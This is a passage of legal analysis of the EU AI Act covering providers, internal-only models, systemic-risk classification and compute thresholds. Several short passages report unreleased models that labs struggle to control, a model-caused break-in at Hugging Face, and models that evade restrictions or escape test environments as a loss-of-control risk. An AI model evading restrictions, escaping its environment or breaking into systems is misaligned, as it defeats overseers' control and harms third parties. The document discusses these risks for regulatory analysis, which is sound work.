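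Making the Brazilian company the provider of the model is harder to justify. It did not develop the model or have it developed, so it does not meet the first condition in Article 3(3). The Commission argues that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, which would be impossible if nobody were responsible. This is a strong argument from practical effect, but the Court does not let purpose override an express condition, and after *Illumina* it might well leave lawmakers to fill the gap. Of the Commission's positions on providers, this one seems the most vulnerable in court. Even if the Court accepted it, the company would have to document training it knew little about, so it might have to stop using the model in Europe.

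### Openly released models

Someone who develops a model and uploads it to a public repository is its provider, and the host of the repository is not. The provider is exempt from preparing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative if the licence lets everyone use, change and redistribute the model freely, and the parameters and basic technical information are public. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires permission above a certain number of users, does not meet this condition. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

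Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for changes below the one-third threshold, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. It advises providers to require customers to report their modifications and cover any resulting fines. A provider that imposes such terms on an openly released model could lose its open-source exemption, because the licence must allow free modification, though the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions.

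A court is unlikely to require the original developer to document changes that strangers make and the developer cannot discover. *Fashion ID* weighs against such a duty, and the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle does not extend to these changes. Small changes to open models may therefore go undocumented unless the modifier is a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that the modifier could still be liable under product liability or general tort law if the modified model causes harm.

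## "Placing on the market" and models used only inside a company

A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market. That condition matters little as long as laboratories sell their best models, but they may stop doing so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November, reports that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and struggle to control them even in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

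If the AI Act doesn't cover internal models, a company could use its strongest model internally for years without being subject to the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Shorter gaps between internal use and release are already normal. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

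### Three definitions

Article 3 contains the definitions that decide whether internal use counts:

- *Placing on the market* (Article 3(9)) means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time.
- *Making available on the market* (Article 3(10)) means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.
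- *Putting into service* (Article 3(11)) means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU.

A bank that builds a loan-assessment program for its own branches in Spain puts the program into service without selling it. But Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service", covers only systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and others, treats the phrase as the Act's term for internal deployment and applies it to models as well. The text of Article 2(1)(a) does not support that extension, because it covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market.

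### Four routes in Article 2(1)

In his chapter for a Cambridge commentary on the Act's model rules, Pistillo finds four ways Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, could cover internal use. The commentary's general editor believes that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

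| Wording in Article 2(1) | How it could cover internal use | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Providers "putting into service" | A company gives its EU staff a system it built | Systems |
| (a) Providers "placing on the market" | The same, if use in the company's own business counts as use on the market | Systems and models |
| (b) Deployers in the EU | EU-based staff use the system | Systems |
| (c) Output "used in the Union" | EU-based staff use the results of a system that runs abroad | Systems |

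"Putting into service" is the firmest basis for covering internal systems, because its definition includes own use. The provider also specifies a system's intended purpose, which can be entirely internal. The rules on deployers and on output depend on where people work. If a US laboratory runs an automated researcher on American servers and sends the results to its Paris office, staff there use the system's output in the EU.

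Pistillo is more hesitant about "placing on the market". The Act does not define "in the course of a commercial activity", so he looks to other EU texts. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, equates commercial activity with providing goods in a business-related context. The 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this basis, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees for their work.

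Both comparisons also help the developer. Lawmakers wrote own-business use into the deforestation regulation but not into Article 3(10), even though they put "own use" into the next definition. Under the Blue Guide's general rule, a company does not place goods on the market by manufacturing them for its own use, unless the relevant law covers own use. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026) reproduces this rule for makers of nonwoven fabrics. Cooley's *EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) points out that the latest edition of the guide appears to contradict the rule with an example in which a manufacturer supplies its own employees. The guide does not bind the courts, and the law firm Noerr accuses the Commission of using the guide's passages on online trade to claim legislative powers it does not have.

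Pistillo accepts that the wide reading may strain the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would make the term hardly any different from "putting into service". A court that tries to give each term its own effect would probably reject that reading.

Applying the Act to an internal system also achieves little by itself. A program that screens job applicants is on the high-risk list, but an assistant that writes code is not. The duties that matter most for a powerful general-purpose model are in the Act's chapter on models.

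### From the system to the model

Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive, which reaches the model through the system around it:

1. The models that leading laboratories use internally are usually general-purpose.
2. To get useful work from a model, a company has to build it into an AI system with access to code and computers.
3. When the company gives that system to its own staff, it puts the system into service.
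4. Under *Recital 97*, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. No exclusion applies, so the model rules do.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The European Commission's AI Act help desk also considers that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The third premise holds only if the company uses the system "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that this phrase is unclear. Giving a few engineers in Dublin access might be enough. If so, a company could avoid the Act by restricting the system to its offices outside the EU.

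### Can a recital make internal use count?

The fourth premise relies on a recital, which can clarify an article but cannot add a rule to it. If customers receive the system, such as a chatbot app containing the developer's own model, the recital only explains Article 3(10), because the developer supplies the model as part of the product. If the company keeps the system for itself, nobody else receives anything, and it is much less clear that the article's wording covers that case.

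The AI Office's best textual argument is that a company can apparently "supply" something to itself under the Act, because Article 3(11) refers to supply "for own use", although the word normally implies a recipient. The recital could then help a court read Article 3(10) in the same way. The developer would answer that lawmakers added "own use" to Article 3(11) because "supply" alone does not include it, and that they deliberately limited "putting into service" to systems. It could add that the recital's sentence would still have an effect if it did not cover own use, since a company also puts a system into service when it supplies it directly to a customer for first use. The developer's reading seems somewhat better.

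Other sentences in Recital 97 help the AI Office more. One would exempt a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if this does not affect people's rights. Lawmakers would hardly have needed that exemption if internal use could never trigger the duties. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) read the two sentences together, so that a model with systemic risk could not benefit from the exemption.

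According to the European Commission's FAQ on its 2025 guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This reverses the recital's exemption but does not strictly follow from it, because the recital says when the duties do not apply, not that they apply in every other situation. The FAQ also does not mention models with systemic risk here, so it is unclear whether the Commission still thinks that any internal use of such a model is enough. The word "always" does not necessarily settle this, because "relevant obligations" can simply mean the duties of a company that is already a provider.

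Pistillo also argues from purpose. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems around them, it would cover internal systems that use weaker, specialised models but not those that use the most capable ones. The developer has a good reply, because Article 2(1)(a) would still cover every internal system and only the extra duties for models would be missing. The Act's safety aim still supports the AI Office's position, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. But a court that followed *Illumina* might leave such a gap for lawmakers to close.

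Some disputes would not require courts to decide whether internal use alone counts as placing a model on the market. If a company sells one version of a model and keeps a stronger version from the same training run for internal use, the Commission treats both as one model and could argue that it is already on the market.

### The exclusions for research and development

Under Article 3(63), a model does not count as a general-purpose model while a company uses it for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. Recital 97 limits this to models used for that "sole purpose". The research and testing exclusion in Article 2(8) likewise ends when a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

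Neither provision settles whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If it does, the exclusions end when staff start using the model for ordinary work. Otherwise, the exclusion in Article 2(8) could last as long as the company uses the model only internally. Development and use can also overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. On his reading, the exclusion would cover the continuing training but not the use of a system built on a snapshot.

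Article 2(6) has no such time limit. It excludes systems and models that a company develops specifically for scientific research and development and puts into service solely for that purpose. Under recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act, and product-oriented research gets only the pre-release exclusion. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is science, but Article 2(6) would not cover that model if Anthropic trained it for many kinds of work or if its staff also use it to write product code.

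The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product further or scaling up its production. Pistillo draws two criteria from REACH, scale and purpose. Both would favour exempting "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the failure in a laboratory. Improving the training process for the next commercial model would count as product-oriented.

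The comparison has limits, which Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research despite its enormous scale, and the GDPR's recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Purpose is also hard to use as the only test, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later. A court would probably still rely mainly on purpose, since recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research for products and does not mention size.

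Recital 109's exemption for scientific research seems broader than Article 2(6)'s, because it covers people who "develop or use" models. Pistillo argues that the recital cannot override Article 2(6), which requires a company both to have developed the model for research and to use it only for research.

### Three internal models

#### A model that writes the company's own code

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco trains a new model, sells no version of it, and lets its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use it to write software. The company has put an AI system into service in the EU, but few of the Act's rules for AI systems apply to a coding assistant.

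For the model, the answer depends partly on what "essential" means. Software that manages the office calendar is clearly inessential. If the model writes the software behind a chatbot the company sells, the AI Office could call that work essential. The company could answer that people could have written the same software, and almost everything a business does contributes to its products in some way. A court would probably read "essential" fairly narrowly, because otherwise few internal uses would be exempt.

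If the model has systemic risk, the exemption may not be available. The AI Office would still have to persuade the court that a company supplies a model on the EU market when it gives the model to its own engineers, which is the weakest part of the Office's case.

#### A model that trains a model later sold in the EU

Suppose a company uses an unreleased Model A to generate training data and run experiments for Model B, which it then sells in the EU. The company has clearly placed Model B on the market. Model A may be literally essential to that product, so the Commission would probably treat it as placed on the market too.

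The company could argue under Article 2(8) that everything Model A did was development work on Model B before Model B's release. Pistillo reads the provision as concerning work on a model before that model's own release, not the use of one model to do research on another. The company could also cite Article 3(63), since it uses Model A for "development", but the words "before they are placed on the market" suggest that lawmakers meant preparing a model for its own release. Because the Court interprets exclusions strictly, Pistillo's reading seems more likely to prevail. Article 2(6) would not help the company, because the research is for a product.

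Even so, the AI Office would have to show that using Model A internally counts as supplying it. Acting through Model B may be easier. The provider must document how it developed Model B and, if Model B has systemic risk, must also assess risks that stem from its development.

#### A model behind a service for EU customers

Suppose European insurers send claims to an American company, which checks them for fraud using an unreleased model on servers in the United States. The insurers receive only a verdict and may not know that the model exists. The model is clearly essential to a service for third parties, and its verdicts can affect the rights of people who made honest claims.

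The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a 2001 product liability case. A Danish hospital pharmacy had made a fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and a defect in the fluid made the kidney unusable. The county that owned the hospital argued that it had never "put into circulation" a product that stayed under its control. The Court rejected this defence because the hospital had used the fluid to provide a medical service to the patient. The judgment does not decide the point for the AI Act, because the legal term was different and the Court was interpreting a defence strictly. But it makes it harder to argue that a product has to leave its maker's premises before it counts as supplied.

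The AI Office could add that a company should not be able to escape the rules by having an employee pass on the model's answers. This is the strongest of the three cases for applying the model rules. Such cases could become common. Mills reports that some see keeping frontier models inside the companies as a solution, with customers getting access through products for business, science or mathematics.

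The argument is much weaker if the model only helps to create something else. If a company uses an internal model to discover a medicine that it then sells in the EU, the model may have been essential to the product, but nobody would ordinarily say that the company supplied the model.

### How California's law covers internal use

California's lawmakers avoided most of these problems by explicitly covering internal use. Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large one if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million,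 so these duties do not depend on whether it sells the model.

The California law is weak evidence of what the EU's lawmakers meant, because it is foreign and dates from the year after the AI Act. A developer in an EU case might still cite it to show that lawmakers who want to regulate internal use can easily write it into the text, but the words "own use" in Article 3(11) are better evidence of that.

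California's rules on internal use are clearer, but its enforcement powers are weaker. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's maximum fines, and the state, unlike the AI Office, has no power to evaluate a model itself.

The nearest EU equivalent is in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must also report how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They prepare this report before placing the model on the market, so the AI Office may never receive one for a model that stays inside the company.

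## "Systemic risk"

The stricter duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines that risk, Article 3(64) defines the "high-impact capabilities" it has to come from, and Article 51 determines which models belong to the class. It helps to distinguish the risk, the capabilities and the class because a model can enter the class before anyone has found a particular danger in it, and a dangerous model can fall outside it.

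### Definitions that refer to one another

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers.

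Article 3(64) measures capabilities only against those of the most advanced models and does not mention danger. Carey (2025) calls this recursive in *Regulating Uncertainty*. The most advanced models at any moment have high-impact capabilities however harmless they are, because they match themselves. An ability to plan cyberattacks could stop being high-impact once better models appear, even though the attacks would do as much damage as before.

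The classification procedure is circular. A model enters the systemic-risk class because it has high-impact capabilities. Its provider may then argue that it presents no systemic risk, but to judge that argument the Commission has to apply Article 3(65), which itself refers to high-impact capabilities. A court could still avoid this circularity, because the article's list of harms and its value-chain condition have meanings that don't depend on capabilities. A provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and argue only about those conditions.

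### Which models are "the most advanced"?

Article 3(64) does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best model counted, hardly any others could match it and the class would be almost empty. The plural "models" suggests a leading group.

It is also unclear whether a model should be compared with the most advanced models at the time of its release or with the most advanced models now. If the comparison moves, a model that equalled the leaders on release in early 2025 but lags far behind them in December 2026 has lost its high-impact capabilities without changing. The text mostly supports a moving comparison. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Article 52(5) lets some providers ask whether their model "can still be considered" to present systemic risks, so lawmakers expected models to leave the class. But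 the Act's safety aim favours a fixed comparison, because a model remains just as useful to someone making a pathogen after newer models overtake it.

A comparison that shifts as models improve is hard to apply. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In November 2025 the index gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154 points, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could tell with confidence whether a rival scoring 152 matched it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

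A model may also lead in one field and trail in the rest. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models, mentions state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output. This supports comparing image generators with other image generators, so a model could be designated without being the best at everything. But it could also lead to designating the best of a weak type of model, which would hardly need the strictest duties.

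### Do loss of control and discrimination count?

Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risks, and two of them test the definition in different ways. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a model that acts against its operators' wishes. The other is harmful bias and discrimination.

Loss of control easily meets the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because a weak model cannot do much on its own initiative. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable. The condition that the risk can spread through the value chain is less clearly met. If a tendency to evade restrictions survives training, every product built on the model may inherit it, and the risk then spreads as Article 3(65) describes. But a model that escapes from its developer's own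 test environment harms others without passing through a value chain. The AI Office could answer that the risk only has to be capable of spreading that way, and that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. That answer should be enough if the developer also sells the model.

Whether discrimination can count as a systemic risk depends on the meaning of "specific". A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too, so the risk isn't limited to the most advanced models. If "specific to" means "found only in", discrimination never qualifies. If it means "arising from", discrimination qualifies when a model's abilities lead many companies to rely on it and they all reproduce the same bias. Recital 110 supports the looser meaning, since its example of discrimination would be pointless under the strict one. A court could rely on the recital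 for that meaning, but it could not treat every biased answer from a leading model as a systemic risk, because the article still requires a significant impact on the EU market.

Every company that signs the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice must assess loss of control, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but the compulsory list does not include discrimination. Carey criticised an earlier draft for moving fundamental rights into a category of risks for "potential consideration", and expects developers to concentrate on what they can measure technically. The code cannot narrow Article 3(65), so a company that follows the code could still face the argument that it overlooked a systemic risk.

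### The same phrase in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires very large online platforms, such as Zalando, and very large search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not define the term. Article 34 lists risks they must assess at least once a year, including illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, regards this list as open-ended. The AI Act's definition looks closed by comparison, although Palumbo thinks its phrase "society as a whole" makes it almost as open in practice.

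The two laws differ more clearly on where the risk comes from. The DSA treats a service as posing systemic risk because so many people use it, while the AI Act can treat a model with few customers the same way because of what it can do. This limits how far the Commission or a developer can rely on DSA cases. A judgment on how serious a harm to elections must be could also apply under the AI Act, but a judgment on reach would help much less with a powerful model that only a few laboratories use.

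Some companies now have to comply with both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's effects on fundamental rights under the DSA, which expressly mentions non-discrimination. Anyone complaining about systematic bias in ChatGPT has a firmer basis in the DSA than in the AI Act, which mentions discrimination only in a recital.

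Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a very large online platform or search engine "should be presumed" to meet the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act (DSA) does not cover. No article contains this presumption, so OpenAI could not safely rely on it. It would also be of little use for loss of control, which the DSA's list of systemic risks does not mention.

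### How a model enters the class

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 counts toward this threshold any computation that improves the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The presumption is one of three ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk.

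| Route | Trigger | Who acts first | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 training operations | Provider notifies the Commission | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Actual capabilities, Article 51(1)(a) | Tests show that the model matches the most advanced models | Provider notifies the Commission | Arguments submitted with the notification |
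| Designation, Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | Equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | Request for reassessment, at the earliest after six months |

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for systemic risk or when it becomes known that it will. Developers book computing capacity long before a large training run, so the deadline may expire before the model exists.

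Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. They include the number of parameters, the training data and compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, and the numbers of business and private users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach. Carey points out that the Act does not specify whether the list is exhaustive or how much each criterion counts.

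The AI Act is unclear on whether the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk mainly because it is widely used. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, so the Commission could apparently designate a mediocre model that thousands of companies use. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. A court might resolve this conflict by letting wide use make up for a small gap in capability but not a large one.

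Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, but it cannot rewrite the definitions in Articles 3(64) and 3(65). The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission issued its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025.

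### What ByteDance had to prove

The best guide to contesting the presumption is a case about TikTok under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its size and its user numbers over three years exceed set thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, against a threshold of 45 million. Its owner, ByteDance, did not dispute the figures but argued that they were misleading. The Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper anyway in September 2023.

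In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court explained how a company can rebut the DMA's presumption that it is a gatekeeper. The company must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it is not one. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them without a full investigation. The court held that ByteDance bore the burden of proof and had to cast doubt on the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility", rejecting the company's view that raising doubts should be enough to obtain an investigation.

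The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use. A recital in the DMA limits evidence to matters directly related to the thresholds, but the judges held that this does not exclude arguments without numbers. They reasoned that a company could never rebut a presumption based on the number of years it had exceeded the user thresholds if that number were the only evidence it could use.

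ByteDance still lost on the facts. It argued that its high market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the appeal hearing in May 2026, reports that the General Court found the Commission wrong to dismiss low turnover as irrelevant, but also found that ByteDance had not shown that it couldn't use its wealth in Europe. ByteDance also argued that most TikTok users had accounts on rival networks. The judges said this was to be expected because Facebook and Instagram were there first.

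Other companies have avoided designation. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright, and Wolters Kluwer notes that it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service after investigating them.

ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed on 15 October 2026 that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the high plausibility standard and said the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi added that the Commission must open an investigation if a company presents such arguments, although the DMA's wording is "may". The Court had asked him to address only part of the appeal. No judgment appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

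### Does the same standard apply to AI models?

Article 52(2) of the AI Act borrows much of the DMA's language. A provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to demonstrate that, "exceptionally", its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission would have a good case for applying the DMA's high standard here too.

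A developer could reply that the AI Act omits "manifestly", which the General Court relied on, along with "exceptionally", to set the high standard. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the judges' use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. If the Court of Justice agrees, the standard will depend mostly on "manifestly", which the AI Act lacks.

But the rest of Article 52 is less favourable to the provider. ByteDance only needed to raise enough doubt about the presumption to justify an investigation, in which it could have contested the designation itself. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so the provider must demonstrate at once that its model presents no systemic risks. If it fails, the Commission must reject its arguments. The AI Act's standard may therefore be at least as hard to meet, even without the word "manifestly".

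A provider should have more freedom in its choice of evidence than a gatekeeper has under the DMA, because the AI Act has no counterpart to the DMA recital that limits it. Test results must count, since otherwise no provider could rebut a presumption based on compute. It is less clear whether safeguards count. A provider might argue that its model refuses dangerous requests so reliably that it presents no systemic risk, and that this is one of the model's "specific characteristics". If this argument succeeded, a provider could escape the duty to assess and reduce risks by claiming to have already reduced them, and nobody would check afterwards whether the safeguards still worked. A court concerned with the Act's practical effect would probably reject it.

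### A large model with modest ability

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, but its methods are outdated and the model performs like the best models of two years earlier. The presumption still applies.

The company's most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it does not match the most advanced models. That argument does not quite fit Article 52(2), which covers a model that meets the condition of high-impact capabilities but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks. The company could claim that, because it denies that the model meets the condition, the word "exceptionally" does not apply and the ordinary rules of proof do. The Commission could answer that the Act provides only one procedure for contesting the classification, and that recital 112 treats a model above the threshold as exceptional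 if it presents no systemic risks. The Commission probably has the better argument on procedure, but the company has a strong point on substance, because a risk cannot be specific to high-impact capabilities that the model does not have.

The company's evidence would also be more direct than ByteDance's, because test results measure a model's abilities, while training compute is a proxy for them. If the model fell well behind the leading models on a wide range of tests, beyond any margin of error, the Commission would need a good reason to prefer the compute figure. It could argue that the tests missed abilities that users would later bring out, for instance by giving the model better tools, or that the company had compared its model with too few leading models.

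Timing may hurt an AI developer more than the standard of proof. Schrepel reports Biondi's view that the DMA requires all rebuttal evidence to come with the notification. If the Court took the same view of Article 52(2), a developer that notified the Commission before training would have to rely on forecasts. Read literally, Article 52(5) would not help, because it offers reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated, not to those covered only by the presumption. A platform already has its user numbers when it notifies the Commission, but an AI developer may not yet have a model to test, which is a good argument for letting AI developers submit test results later.

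### A highly capable model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with only 6 × 10^24 operations, but the model equals the leaders in programming, biology and hacking. The model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it still has them under Article 51(1)(a). It therefore counts as a model with systemic risk from the moment it matches the leaders, and the duty to notify within two weeks applies. The developer has to work this out by comparing its model with its rivals' models, some of which it cannot test properly.

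If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII, but it has to make the case without a presumption. Benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools would support designation, while compute and perhaps the number of users would count against it. Since Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for capabilities alone, a small number of users should not prevent it. The developer could ask for a reassessment six months later, but only for new reasons, such as better models having overtaken its own.

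Highly capable models trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may become common. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. The Claude figure is ten times the EU's threshold, so it does not show that leading models have already fallen below it. Outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, so the Commission cannot rely on public estimates. Kaplan also still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

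Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that took 9 × 10^25 operations in December 2024, nine times the threshold, would take 10^25 in December 2026 and about 3 × 10^24 a year later. An equally capable model would then be well below the threshold.

The Commission cannot solve this by changing the compute threshold alone. Lowering it to catch efficient models would also catch more outdated models, and raising it to exclude outdated models would miss more of the efficient ones. A better remedy is to add benchmarks and other indicators under Article 51(3).

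A legal threshold could be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but objects that it ignores the later training, is easy to manipulate and would push companies to rely more on that training. A legal threshold would have the same weaknesses, and companies that want to avoid crossing it would have an incentive to exploit them.

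### Has the Act made the uncertainty permanent?

Carey argues that the category of systemic risk "institutionalises" uncertainty, because lawmakers did not know which dangers these models would create and built that question into the law instead of settling it. On this view, high-impact capabilities depend on whatever the best models can do, the threshold reflects the performance of past models, and the Commission's power to change both postpones the decision again. Carey compares the category to what the sociologist Niklas Luhmann called empty formulas, which leave every problem open while giving the impression that something is happening.

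One argument for open terms is that they keep pace with technology. If lawmakers had listed specific dangers in 2023, they might well have left out agents that break into other companies' computers. A definition based on foreseeable harm to public security covers such agents without an amendment. Carey partly agrees, because rigid rules prevent regulators from adapting. The article gives the example of EU rules on fishing nets. These protected small fish because scientists thought this would preserve stocks, until experts objected that catching the largest fish damaged the stock's genetic make-up.

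Carey's criticism is weakest on the compute threshold. A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which makes the threshold the most predictable part of the system. Carey also objects that the threshold wrongly assumes that smaller models are safe, but a model below it can still enter the systemic-risk class through its capabilities or by designation. In Carey's example, a smaller model becomes dangerous when someone builds it into critical infrastructure. That danger comes mainly from the use rather than from unusual ability, and Annex III classifies AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, although those rules do not apply until December 2027.

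The criticism is much stronger against Article 3(64). Open wording usually adapts because judges apply a stable idea, such as "foreseeable harm to public security", to new facts. But Article 3(64) only ranks models against the most capable ones. A harmless model would stay in the class while it led, and a dangerous one would drop out once others overtook it. A court could reduce the problem by reading "the most advanced" as a broad group and by giving real weight to the harms in Article 3(65) when a provider contests its classification. Only lawmakers could replace the ranking with a fixed level of dangerous capability, because the text clearly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison.

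## How closely courts check the regulator's reading

If a developer went to court to challenge the Commission's designation of its model as having systemic risk, the judges would have to decide what "the most advanced models" means and whether this model matches them. EU judges decide the meaning of a legal term themselves and do not have to defer to the Commission. If applying the term takes a complex technical assessment, though, they leave that to the Commission and look mainly for manifest error, incomplete evidence and poor reasoning. A developer with a good argument about wording is therefore better placed than one that only disagrees with the Commission's test results.

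### What judges check in a technical assessment

Courts can strike down a regulator's decision even when their review is limited. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted the customs exemption for scientific instruments that had no European equivalent. The Commission decided that an equivalent existed. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had discretion over such a technical question, but held that this made procedural guarantees more important. The Commission had to examine every relevant aspect carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. The Court declared the decision invalid because the Commission had never heard the university and had relied on a group of experts without establishing that they knew the relevant sciences. It did not rule on whether the microscopes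 were equivalent.

In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Commission had blocked Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, which made equipment for plastic bottles. It had forecast that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for that equipment. The lower court annulled the veto, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment. According to Agence Europe (2005), the Court of Justice found that the lower court had properly explained why the Commission's evidence was insufficient, incomplete and inconsistent. Judges may check whether evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Mendes (2016) uses these two cases to show that EU courts do not always defer to the administration.

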